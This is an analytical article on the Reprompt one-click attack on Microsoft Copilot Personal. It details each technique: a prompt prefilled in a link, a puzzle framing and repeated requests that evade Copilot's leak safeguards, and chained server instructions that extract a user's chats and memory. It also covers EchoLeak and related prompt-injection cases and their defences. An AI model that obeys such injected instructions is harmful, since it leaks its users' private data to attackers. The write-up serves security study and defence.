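# The Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot: one-click data theft, disclosed in January 2026

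## Copilot Personal, prefilled links and prompt injection

Reprompt is an attack on Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the AI assistant. Dolev Taler of Varonis Threat Labs, a data-security company's research arm, found it, and Varonis disclosed it on 14 January 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site. Copilot then followed instructions the attacker had written into the link and began sending details about the user to the attacker's server. The researchers demonstrated the attack as a proof of concept. They obtained a target's name, location and details of specific events from the Copilot chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), and the attack kept running after the user closed the chat. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) divides the attack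 into three techniques: placing a prompt in a link, having Copilot do everything twice to get past a leak check, and feeding it further instructions from the attacker's server.

### What Copilot Personal holds about its user

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Copilot Personal is the free assistant that Microsoft itself calls simply Microsoft Copilot. In a guide for administrators, Microsoft describes it as a tool for personal tasks that draws on information from the internet, and warns people never to put sensitive work information into it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a separate assistant for organisations. Employees sign in with a work or school account, and the assistant can search the email and files that account can open. Varonis reported that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

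Copilot Personal works without an account, but Microsoft reserves chat history and several other features for people who sign in. It keeps signed-in users' conversations for 18 months by default, according to its *Privacy FAQ for Microsoft Copilot*. A feature called personalization also picks out key details from those conversations, such as the user's name, interests and goals, and stores them as a memory for later chats. Personalization is on by default where Microsoft offers it; the FAQ lists six countries without it, including Brazil, China and South Korea. Users can edit the memory or turn the feature off, but turning it off doesn't delete old conversations.

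Microsoft also says that Copilot's memory does not retain demographic or other sensitive data. The FAQ describes no such filter for the chat history, which may be why the same page advises people not to mention matters like their health or religion. On Windows, the app also displays recently opened files, although Microsoft says the app does not scan the computer or upload files on its own.

This is much less than a company's mailbox holds, but it still records what someone has been planning and asking about, mostly in their own words. An attacker who could question the assistant as the user would not need to know in advance what was there.

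At the time of Reprompt, the consumer and enterprise Copilot apps were separate. Microsoft began to merge them in August 2026. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that the change started with a small group of users and included a colour cue to show whether a person is in a business or a personal account. Personal and work accounts stay separate in the new app, and Microsoft states that data does not flow between them.

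### Prefilled links and the signed-in session

The part of a web address after the question mark, called the query string, carries data as named values, or parameters. Search engines commonly use a parameter named q for the search terms, so a link can open a page of results directly. Hunner (2024) found that ChatGPT and Claude accepted questions in the same way and explained how to register them in a browser as if they were search engines. The user then types a question into the address bar, and the browser inserts it into the link and opens a new chat. *Chat faster with AI Chatbots from Chrome's Address Bar*, a guide to such shortcuts, lists the equivalent for Copilot, Perplexity, Mistral and others. Much of the industry offered the q parameter as a convenience, and Microsoft had no special reason to think of it as a weak point.

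Anyone can write a prefilled link, and the person who clicks it may never look at the text inside. Microsoft (2026) described companies that exploited this by putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages and hiding extra instructions in the links, such as telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant receives the whole text as if the visitor had written it.

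A prefilled link is more dangerous if the page submits the text as well as filling the input box. Without automatic submission, Reprompt would have needed a second action from the victim. In its Reprompt disclosure, Varonis describes Copilot running the text as soon as the page loaded, as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Taler likewise told Ars Technica that the malicious task ran immediately after the click. But Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), an account of a later flaw in the same product, states that the q parameter alone only fills the box, so the user would still have to press Enter, and that a second, undocumented parameter was needed to run the prompt automatically. Varonis does not reconcile the two descriptions. Microsoft may have changed the parameter's behaviour between the two investigations, which would make both correct.

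The attack also relied on the session, the signed-in state that lets Copilot act for a user without asking for a password again. When a signed-in user follows a link to Copilot, the page opens in their account, whether the link came from their own bookmarks or a stranger's email. The attacker's prompt therefore ran with access to the user's chat history and memory, and the attacker did not have to learn the password or take over the account.

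Copilot can access more data in a session if the user has set up connectors, which are authorised links to other services such as Gmail. In the CoSnitch tests, Copilot retrieved the full text of emails from a connected inbox, including one that contained a password. Reprompt did not require a connector.

### Why the assistant follows a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection, as the term applies to Reprompt, means getting an AI assistant to follow instructions from someone other than its user. (Security researchers also use the term for users who try to override a developer's rules.) Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and any outside material as a single text. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application joins the page's text to the request and passes both to the model. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions in ordinary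 language, and the page can contain such instructions too. Nothing in the combined text forces the model to treat the request as a command and the page only as material to summarize.

SQL injection is an older, related problem with a better remedy. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name, and a badly built website runs it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that developers can counter this by checking that the input has the expected structure. Free-form language has no fixed structure to check. For example, a request to compile the project files is normal in an email between colleagues, but an assistant could also carry it out as an instruction.

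Developers can still mark the boundary between instructions and outside text. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes one method, called Spotlighting. The application puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, and the model is given a standing instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Microsoft calls the underlying risk inherent in modern language models, so it also tries to limit the damage from successful injections, for example by blocking known ways of getting data out.

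The same document distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In the direct form, the attacker is the model's user; in the indirect form, the attacker inserts text into an exchange between the model and a victim. In *CoSnitch*, Varonis instead distinguishes them by where the text arrives. Injection is direct when the attacker controls the input field, and indirect when the attacker plants instructions in outside content that the model processes for the victim.

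The two definitions usually give the same result, but they differ on the first step of Reprompt. The injection was direct under Varonis's definition because the attacker's text arrived in the user's own input box, but indirect under Microsoft's because the user was the victim and had not written the text. Copilot fetched the later instructions from the attacker's server as web content, so they were indirect under both definitions.

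The two stages need different fixes. The security news site The Hacker News gives the root cause of Reprompt as the AI system's inability to distinguish instructions that a user enters from those sent in a request. That is a fair account of the later stage, but it fits the first stage less well. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's words from outside data would have followed the opening prompt, because the Copilot page had presented the attacker's text as the user's words. Spotlighting probably would not have helped either, because it applies only to text that developers have already classed as external. The fault at that stage was in the web application, and an ordinary fix is to leave prefilled text in the box until the user chooses to send it. Varonis similarly advises vendors to treat prefilled prompts as untrusted input from start to finish. There is no comparably simple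 fix for the instructions in fetched pages.

### EchoLeak and the claim of a fundamental difference

Seven months before Reprompt, on 11 June 2025, the research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and knew of no attacks on customers that used it.

EchoLeak began with an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker got the instructions past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter by wording them as though they were for the human recipient. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject it appeared to cover. To make a match more likely, the researchers gave it sections on staff onboarding, human-resources questions and leave, each followed by the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the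 email along with genuine material, picked out the most sensitive information it could access and wrote it into the address of an image. When the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, the request passed through a Microsoft Teams service that the page's security rules permitted, and the data reached the attacker.

Ravia calls this a zero-click attack that does not rely on specific user behaviour. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but both recorded that it required no user interaction, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Varonis disagreed in *EchoLeak in Microsoft Copilot* (2025), arguing that user interaction was a key part of the attack because the victim had to send Copilot prompts matching the content of the email. Reddy and Gujral also assume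 a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The victim never had to touch anything the attacker sent, but did have to ask Copilot a question, a condition easily met by an employee whose company has bought the assistant.

In January 2026, Varonis called Reprompt "fundamentally different" from flaws such as EchoLeak, saying that it needed no user prompt, plugin or connector. The first difference is real, because the link supplied the prompt and the victim did not have to ask Copilot anything. The other two do little to distinguish the attacks. EchoLeak needed no plugin either, and its victim did not have to enable a connector, because Microsoft 365 Copilot reaches mail and files through Microsoft Graph, which is built into the product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses EchoLeak under the heading of privileged connectors, but in that sense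 of "connector" every customer had one from the start.

The two attacks also share a design. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's article, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In Willison's account, such an attack needs access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. In Reprompt, the private data was in the user's chats and memory, the malicious text came from the attacker's link and server replies, and Copilot could send data out by fetching web addresses. Only the delivery and the trigger were new, and "fundamentally" overstates that difference.

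| | EchoLeak | Reprompt |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal |
| Delivery | An email to a work mailbox | A link to Microsoft's Copilot site |
| Victim's part | Asking Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Clicking the link while signed in |
| Private data within reach | Work email, files and chats | Copilot chats, memory and basic personal details |

Reprompt required less use of the assistant than EchoLeak did. A person who had signed in once and then ignored Copilot for weeks was still exposed, and the attacker did not have to wait for a suitable question. But EchoLeak required less cooperation with the attacker, since the victim could ignore the email completely and still lose data during an ordinary working day. This second difference is probably more important for the victim. A careful person can decline to click a link, and Varonis's advice to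 Copilot Personal users starts with that, whereas Ravia knew of no user behaviour or administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak.

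## How one click led to continuing data theft

Reprompt used three techniques to steal data through a link to Copilot. Parameter-to-prompt injection made Copilot run the text in the link, the double-request technique let the data Copilot found leave the user's account, and the chain-request technique kept the theft going.

### Parameter-to-prompt injection

Parameter-to-prompt injection is prompt injection through text in a link's parameter. Reprompt used the q parameter, and Copilot ran the text in it as soon as the page loaded, according to Varonis's original account.

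Unlike the sender of the EchoLeak email, the attacker did not have to wait for the victim to ask a suitable question.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes a later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, calls this a relatively new class of vulnerability. Reprompt was not the first example, and Varonis credits earlier research by two other security companies, Tenable and LayerX.

Tenable told OpenAI in April 2025 that ChatGPT submitted the text in its own q parameter as soon as a link opened, without asking the user to confirm. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes a link that tells ChatGPT to answer every question with the same word and to save that rule in its memory, so the effect outlasts the chat. A link could also tell ChatGPT to summarize a web page where the attacker had placed further instructions. This is close to the later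 stages of Reprompt, in which the link served only to get the assistant to the attacker's server.

LayerX used a link to steal data through Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity that has a built-in assistant. One click made the assistant search its memory and the services the user had connected, then send the results to an outside server. In its proofs of concept, LayerX took messages from a connected email account and invitations from a calendar. LayerX says only that the instructions were part of the link's query string; Olejnik, writing about the same attack, places them in the q parameter. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from being sent out, but the researchers got past it by having the assistant encode the data first, so that it no longer looked like an email or a calendar entry. They reported the flaw on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could see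 no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

Stealing data through one click on a link to an AI assistant had a precedent. Reprompt differed in how it got past the leak check and in letting the attacker send new instructions after the click.

The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons also used prefilled links, and free tools generated the buttons for them. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. None of these companies was stealing data, and Microsoft did not measure how many of the attempts succeeded. Still, an attacker in early 2026 could have used this existing method to deliver a prompt.

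Leaving the text in the box until the user presses Enter would have stopped parameter-to-prompt injection, but OpenAI tried to avoid slowing down address-bar shortcuts. It released a fix to all users by 30 April 2025, but Tenable found a week later that the problem remained. In July, almost three months after the first report, OpenAI said that it had used the sec-fetch-site header to decide whether to submit text automatically. Browsers attach this header to a request to show whether it came from another website or directly from the user. ChatGPT can therefore run a question typed into the address bar and hold back one that arrives through a link on another website. The header may be less useful for links in a separate mail program, because no website sent the user to ChatGPT.

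### Copilot's two safeguards

Even after getting a prompt to run, the attacker cannot see the victim's chat, so Reprompt used web addresses to carry the data. When an assistant opens an address, the server receives the whole address and commonly logs it, even if the page there is empty. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into writing something private into an address on the attacker's server and then read it in the server's logs.

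Microsoft had known about this kind of leak for years. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's blog post, says that its author reported a version of it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft responded that May by restricting the images that Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, could load. That kind of restriction applies to what the user's browser displays, but in Reprompt, Copilot fetched the address itself, as it would to read a web page for the user. If Copilot did this on Microsoft's servers, that would also explain why closing the tab did not stop the theft, although Varonis mentions only that the session stayed valid.

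Copilot had two safeguards for fetching web addresses. When a prompt told it to open an address, it usually did so only if there was a valid reason. It could also remove or change sensitive data in the address before opening it. Varonis first tried a plain request to insert the username into an address and fetch it, but the safeguards blocked the attempt.

The researchers then put the same request inside a harmless-looking puzzle. Copilot had to work out an address from several parts, including the user's name, and open it to find the answer. Opening the address was now part of helping the user, and Copilot did it. Varonis does not include the puzzle among the three techniques it names, but without it the first safeguard would still have blocked the request.

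A stricter test of the reason would probably not have helped for long, because an attacker can give any reason an honest user might. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Filters that try to separate malicious from ordinary text usually miss well-developed attacks. OpenAI considers spotting them as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Although the puzzle was a simple case, solving a puzzle is not malicious in itself.

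### The double-request technique

The second safeguard, the leak check, still blocked Copilot from sending the username to the attacker's server. It covered only the first request, so the attacker could get past it by telling Copilot to do each action twice, which is called the double-request technique. The prompt presented the repetition as a way for Copilot to check its own work, a common and sensible request.

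Varonis tested the gap with a made-up phrase that would be easy to recognise. The researchers asked Copilot to make two requests to an address containing the phrase. Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first request but sent it intact on the second.

The test gives clear evidence that the check could fail on a repeated request, but weaker evidence of how the check worked. The phrase was nobody's personal information, so Copilot cannot simply have been comparing the address with the user's details. It may have reacted because the string looked like a password. Varonis does not report how often it ran the test, and a language model can give different results on identical requests, so a check that worked only some of the time could have produced the same two outcomes. But Varonis's full attack also extracted real data, which makes a lucky second attempt an unlikely explanation.

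Varonis guesses that performance was the reason Microsoft checked only the first request, but it offers no evidence from Microsoft. The developers could equally have assumed that a second request was a retry of one they had already checked.

Applying the check to every request would have closed this gap, so Varonis advises vendors to keep their safeguards in force through repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated answers. But that would not have been enough against the encoding that LayerX used on Comet, because a check that fails to recognise disguised data the first time will probably also fail on later requests.

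OpenAI describes a rule under which ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. The rule does not depend on recognising sensitive data. An address that an assistant has just built around someone's name is very unlikely to be in the crawler's index, and repeating the request does not make it more likely to be there.

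A patient attacker can still get small amounts of data past such a rule. Embrace The Red points out that an assistant could spell out a secret using 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, by opening the page for each character in turn. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) demonstrated a similar method against the link check ChatGPT used at the time, using redirect links from Microsoft's Bing search engine, which the check always accepted. Embrace The Red proposes that an assistant should not open the same address more than once in a session, which would make it harder to spell any word with a repeated letter.

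### The chain-request technique

With the puzzle and the repeated request, an attacker could use one link to steal one piece of data. Varonis identified two limits to this method. The attacker had to specify in the link what Copilot should send, so anyone who read the link could tell what the attacker was taking. The link also allowed only one query, so the attacker would need another click to get anything else.

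The chain-request technique removed both limits by moving the questions from the link to the attacker's server. Each reply from the server gave Copilot its next instruction, which, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*, was to send more of the user's information and fetch a further instruction. Copilot did both with one web request, with the answer to the last question in the address and the next question in the server's reply.

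The opening prompt also told Copilot to do whatever it found at the address. Normally, if someone asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an order to send data elsewhere, a well-trained model has grounds to ignore the order because the user didn't ask for it. In Reprompt, the user appeared to have asked Copilot to obey the page. Parameter-to-prompt injection therefore started the attack and also made the server's later instructions appear to have the user's approval.

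How the chain worked with the double request is less clear. If the leak check covered only the first request in a chat, everything after the opening fetch would have escaped it without any repetition. Copilot would have had to repeat every step if the check instead covered the first request to each new address. The opening prompt that Varonis published for the chain does not ask for each action twice, but it tells Copilot to start again if something blocks it, which might have worked in either case.

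### A worked example

Suppose Elena, a nurse in Porto, is signed in to Copilot Personal. She has used it to plan a move to Lyon, and in her last conversation she asked how to tell her employer she was leaving. At 20:40 she clicks a link in an email. The table shows what happens in the opening request and the four stages that Varonis published. The last column shows what someone who had seen only the original link would know.

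| Step | What Copilot receives | What Copilot sends | What the link alone reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | The puzzle, with an instruction to obey the server's replies | Elena's username | That her username will go to an outside server, which can then give Copilot more instructions |
| 1. Time | A reply asking for her local time | 20:40 | That more instructions may come, but not that one concerns the time |
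| 2. Location | A reply asking for her city and country | Porto, Portugal | Nothing about a request for her location |
| 3. What Copilot knows | A reply asking for everything Copilot has learned about her | That she is a nurse and plans to move to Lyon | Nothing about a request for personal details |
| 4. Last conversation | A reply asking for a summary of her latest chat | That she asked how to tell her employer she is leaving | Nothing about a request for her chat history |

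The time and place are of little value alone. The third request is much more useful because it is so general that the attacker does not have to guess that Elena is a nurse or that she is moving. Copilot selects what to include in the answer. The fourth request produces only a summary of the conversation, but in this example the summary is sensitive because it reveals that Elena is leaving, which her employer does not yet know.

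The replies in the four published stages would be the same for every victim. Varonis notes that a server could also base each question on the previous answer, for example by asking for more sensitive details once an answer revealed the victim's industry. With Elena, it might ask for the date of the move or the name of the hospital. The published stages also include reminders to describe the actual user, not a character in a story, which suggests that the fictional setting sometimes confused the model as well as persuading it.

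Elena's link contained a long, strange prompt and the address of an unknown server, which gave anyone who examined it good reason to distrust it. But neither a person nor a program inspecting the link could have listed what would be stolen, because it did not contain the later questions about her location and conversations.

### What would have stopped the chain

One defence is to keep the model that reads web pages away from the user's data. Tenable found that ChatGPT passes browsing to a second model, which identifies itself as SearchGPT and cannot see the user's memories. If Copilot had worked this way, the model reading the attacker's reply would have had no information about Elena to send back. However, Tenable's researchers got around this separation with an attack they called conversation injection. They got SearchGPT to end its answer with new instructions, which ChatGPT followed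 when it later read back through the conversation.

Another defence is to control what data leaves the account, even if an attacker has tricked the assistant. OpenAI's rule about public addresses does this, but it would have protected the summary of Elena's conversation better than the time. An attacker could publish a page in advance for each of the 1,440 minutes in a day and learn the time from the page the assistant opened, but couldn't prepare one for every possible summary of a conversation.

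OpenAI says that when ChatGPT detects that an address would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Microsoft similarly advises developers to check risky actions with the user, which it calls the last line of defence. If Copilot had shown Elena the address and asked for confirmation, she would have seen her username in an address she did not recognise before the server sent its first question. Closing the tab would then have ended the theft, because nobody would have been there to approve the next request.

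## What was demonstrated and what was reported

Varonis got Reprompt to work against Copilot Personal in its own tests, and Microsoft acknowledged the report and changed the product. Varonis also made four broader claims: the attack kept stealing data after the victim closed the tab, there was no limit to the data it could steal, monitoring tools on the victim's side could not detect it, and it bypassed enterprise security controls. The published evidence supports some of these claims much better than others. Several news outlets went further than Varonis and wrote as if criminals had already used the attack.

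### Theft after the tab was closed

Varonis says the theft continues after the user closes the chat because the user's session stays valid. In *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, Underhill (2026) similarly writes that the attack relied on session-level context and did not need the chat to stay open.

A valid session is only part of the explanation, because something still has to carry out the instructions after the page is closed. Later research on CoSnitch, a separate flaw in the same product, supports the idea that Copilot was doing this on Microsoft's servers. The CoSnitch attack used the same ability to fetch web addresses. Varonis reports that its prompt ran to completion even if the user closed the tab as soon as the page had loaded, and that Copilot itself made the web requests that carried the data.

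Varonis published its prompts and a demonstration of Reprompt. It claims that the attacker "maintains control", but does not specify in its written account how long the theft continued after the tab closed. The attacker's server could only reply when Copilot contacted it, so if Copilot hit an error or treated the task as finished, the attacker would have needed another click. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) nevertheless describes "a conversation that never ends" and calls Copilot "a living spy". The published chain has four stages, which Copilot could probably have completed soon after the click.

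Varonis advises users to close the session and report it if an assistant behaves unexpectedly, but it also says that closing the tab would not have stopped Reprompt. Signing out might have stopped it if Copilot checked the session again before each step, but Varonis does not report testing this.

### "No limit" to the data

Varonis wrote that there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take, because the server could base each question on earlier answers. This suggests that the number of questions had no fixed limit, but the type of data was still limited to what Copilot could read. Each answer also had to fit into a web address, and many servers reject very long addresses.

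In its introduction, Varonis suggests that an attacker could ask which files the user had opened that day, where the user lived and what holidays they had planned, but the requests in the published stages cover less information.

| Data | In the published prompts? | Could Copilot Personal reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Username, local time, city and country | Yes | Yes; the researchers obtained a name and location |
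| Details Copilot had learned, and a summary of the last conversation | Yes | Yes; the researchers obtained details of events from the chat history |
| Home address | No, only the city and country | Probably only if the user had mentioned it |
| Holiday plans | Not by name | Yes, if the user had discussed them |
| Files opened that day | No | Not shown |
| Email and calendar | No | Through a connector, as in CoSnitch |

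The files are the weakest example. Microsoft's Windows app displays recently opened files, but the Reprompt link opened Copilot's website, and Varonis does not show Copilot answering a question about files there. In CoSnitch, Copilot reached files through services the user had connected, such as Google Drive and OneDrive (Kantra, 2026, *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*). A Reprompt victim with the same connectors might have been just as exposed, but Varonis presents Reprompt as an attack that needs no connectors and does not explain how Copilot would have seen the files without one.

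Press coverage still repeated Varonis's example. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* is careful on most points but includes file access history in its list of what Reprompt could take. Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability* also lists recent file activity. Neither article adds evidence for the example.

### What monitoring tools could see

Varonis wrote that client-side tools could not detect the theft because the attacker's later instructions came from the server and did not appear in the link. Client-side tools run on the user's device or in the browser, and include antivirus programs, browser extensions and the software companies use to monitor employees' computers.

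If Copilot fetched the addresses from Microsoft's servers, a stronger reason is that the stolen data never passed through the victim's computer on its way to the attacker. Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026) makes this point about CoSnitch, the later attack. Waxell sells software that tracks AI use on company computers, and it concedes that this software would not have detected CoSnitch's prompt or the outgoing data. The admission is credible because it counts against Waxell's own product.

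The link was visible, however, and contained the whole opening prompt. In February 2026, Microsoft published search queries that help administrators find prefilled assistant links in their organisation's email and Teams messages. If a company uses Microsoft's Safe Links service, another query identifies who clicked. The queries look for words such as "remember" and "cite", which do not occur in the opening prompt that Varonis published, so they would have missed it. But an administrator could adapt them to look for prompts that contain an outside web address. For SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* similarly recommends that administrators watch for Copilot links with unusual q parameters.

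These methods could reveal an attempted attack but not what Copilot sent. They would also have been little help to someone using Copilot at home, with no administrator to search their mail. Varonis does not name any monitoring product that it tested, so iTnews's statement that client-side tools "could miss" the instructions is better supported than a claim that they could not detect the theft.

Microsoft could see much more. Its leak check already inspected some web addresses before Copilot opened them. Microsoft could in principle also have recorded the opening prompt, the later addresses and the server's replies, but it has not disclosed which of these it kept. In its CoSnitch account, Varonis argues that the outgoing request looks like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page. That may be true of one request seen from the network, but a series of requests to an unfamiliar server,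 each containing another detail about the user, is more distinctive. Varonis advises AI vendors to use auditing and anomaly detection.

### Enterprise controls and a consumer product

Varonis's disclosure says that Reprompt bypassed enterprise security controls entirely, but also that customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. Both can be true if an employee uses Copilot Personal at work. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot had audit records, organisation-wide rules against sending out sensitive data, and restrictions set by administrators. Copilot Personal had none of these controls, so Reprompt did not have to defeat them.

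If an employee had pasted a confidential contract into Copilot Personal and asked for a shorter version, Reprompt could have sent the attacker a summary of that conversation, and the company's Microsoft 365 audit records would not have shown it. Microsoft's warning against such use does not prevent it. A 2025 blog post, Modern Work Mindset's *How Microsoft Just Opened the Door to Personal AI at Work*, recommended personal Copilot to companies as an easy way for teams to gain experience with AI, provided the companies first checked their controls and set clear policies. None of these sources measures how much company data people had put into Copilot Personal.

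The word "entirely" is harder to defend. Varonis did not publish a test inside a company's network, and some ordinary controls, such as blocking the consumer Copilot site or filtering suspicious links, could have stopped the attack before it began. Underhill recommends link scanning and domain filtering, along with tighter permissions and sensitivity labels across companies' Microsoft 365 content. The permissions and labels would not have helped against Reprompt, which did not reach that content.

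### Evidence of use against real people

Nobody has reported a victim of Reprompt. Malwarebytes wrote on 15 January 2026, the day after the disclosure, that there was no evidence of attacks in the wild, and iTnews also knew of no reports. Neither outlet describes a search for victims.

The lack of reported attacks is meaningful only if someone would have noticed one. A victim might have seen only a Copilot page with an odd prompt, and outside researchers could not see what Copilot sent. Microsoft could have searched whatever records it had, but it did not mention doing so in its statement to SecurityWeek. Attackers also had a long time to exploit the flaw. Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft had fixed it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026). The flaw may also have existed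 before Varonis found it.

Microsoft published its search queries on 10 February, too late to help much. They can cover at most 30 days of records, so an administrator who ran them that day could look back only to about 11 January. Even so, an attacker who sent Reprompt links to thousands of people would have left copies in many mailboxes, and someone would probably have reported one. A few targeted emails could easily have gone unnoticed, so the lack of reports is reasonable evidence against a large campaign but weak evidence against a small one.

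Companies did use prefilled links on real people, though for marketing. Microsoft found companies in finance, health, law and other fields behind the "Summarize with AI" links, including one security vendor. It states that all of them were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. The most aggressive prompts went beyond asking the assistant to trust a site and tried to insert a complete sales pitch into its memory. The makers of the free tools advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

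The companies actually used the entry point that Reprompt exploited, but they were trying to add something to an assistant's memory, whereas Reprompt took information out. Microsoft adds that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot. Its illustration of the danger is fictional: a finance chief commits millions to a supplier that a manipulated assistant recommended.

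The study also provides little evidence about whether criminals used Reprompt. Its 60-day period may have included the last weeks before the patch, but the researchers were looking for prompts aimed at an assistant's memory and might have missed a link built to steal data.

### How the press described it

Some outlets wrote as if thefts had happened. Tom's Guide's *This Microsoft Copilot vulnerability only requires a single click* opens by saying that the flaw "has been allowing attackers to steal" personal information. TechRepublic wrote that Reprompt had "enabled malicious actors to hijack Copilot sessions", and Windows Report's headline said hackers were preparing to exploit the flaw. None of the three identifies an attacker or a victim. Windows Central's headline is more ambiguous, because a flaw can "allow" theft even if nobody has stolen anything.

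Other outlets made the distinction clear. SecurityWeek reported that the attack allowed the researchers themselves to extract data. The Hacker News (2026) presented the malicious email as hypothetical, and Underhill wrote that one click "could have been enough".

Sometimes both versions appeared in one article. TechRadar's headline was *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users*, but the article described an experiment. Malwarebytes correctly reported that there was no evidence of real attacks, but called the Varonis researchers who had bypassed Copilot's safeguards "the attackers". Varonis had encouraged this reading with its own headline, about an attack that "silently steals your personal data", and a line below it mentioning "users' darkest secrets".

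TechRadar used similar language in December 2026 about ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that security researchers found the attacks, that Microsoft had patched all three, and that the researchers knew of no real-world use.

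The sharpest outside criticism came from David Shipley of Beauceron Security, another security company. In comments to CSO Online, reproduced in Beauceron Security's *One click is all it takes*, Shipley called language models "high speed idiots" that cannot tell content from instructions. Shipley wants to limit them to chats in a browser and expects any further access to end in disaster. Shipley was criticizing the whole industry and the businesses that buy its products more than Microsoft. That limit alone would not have prevented the theft, because Copilot Personal was already a chat in a browser. Microsoft would also have had to remove Copilot's ability to open web addresses or its access to the user's history.

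### One main source

Nearly all of this coverage depends on Varonis's post. Windows Report took the story from the news site Bleeping Computer, which was reporting Varonis's research. In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished Varonis's post with credit. The number of articles therefore doesn't show how many people had checked the findings. Ars Technica obtained comments from Taler, and SecurityWeek obtained a statement from Microsoft. Microsoft's statement is the best confirmation from outside Varonis. It acknowledged the reported scenario but did not endorse the claims about unlimited data or undetectable theft.

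No independent reproduction of Reprompt appears to be public. Varonis published the method only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. This protected users, but other researchers could no longer test the attack on the live product.

Varonis sells data security to organisations, so it has a commercial interest in the attack seeming serious. Its post ends with offers of a product demonstration and a free assessment of a company's data risks. This may help explain why its account of a flaw in a consumer assistant begins with enterprise security controls. Varonis is also a Microsoft partner, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing Microsoft. Neither interest makes the technical findings false, and Microsoft could have disputed them because Varonis published its prompts in detail. Varonis also stated plainly that Reprompt did not affect the Copilot product that most of its customers would be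 using.

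## Microsoft's patch and the Copilot flaws that followed

Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data to Hackers* (2026). That was 135 days after the report, and Varonis published the attack the next day. Varonis wrote only that Microsoft had confirmed the patch "as of today's date", so some of the protections may have been in place earlier.

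A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company had "rolled out protections that address the scenario described" and was adding further measures against similar techniques. Microsoft has not published what the protections were. It could have stopped Copilot from running the text in a link, extended the leak check to every request, or trained a filter to recognise the published prompts. Any of these could have stopped the attack as Varonis described it, but a filter for known prompts would be much less effective against reworded ones.

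### Windows updates and the missing CVE

13 January was also Patch Tuesday, the day each month when Microsoft releases security updates for Windows and other products. Malwarebytes and iTnews described the Reprompt fix as part of that release. Red Hot Cyber and ITdaily's *New Reprompt attack technique lets hackers abuse Microsoft Copilot sessions* advised readers to install the latest updates.

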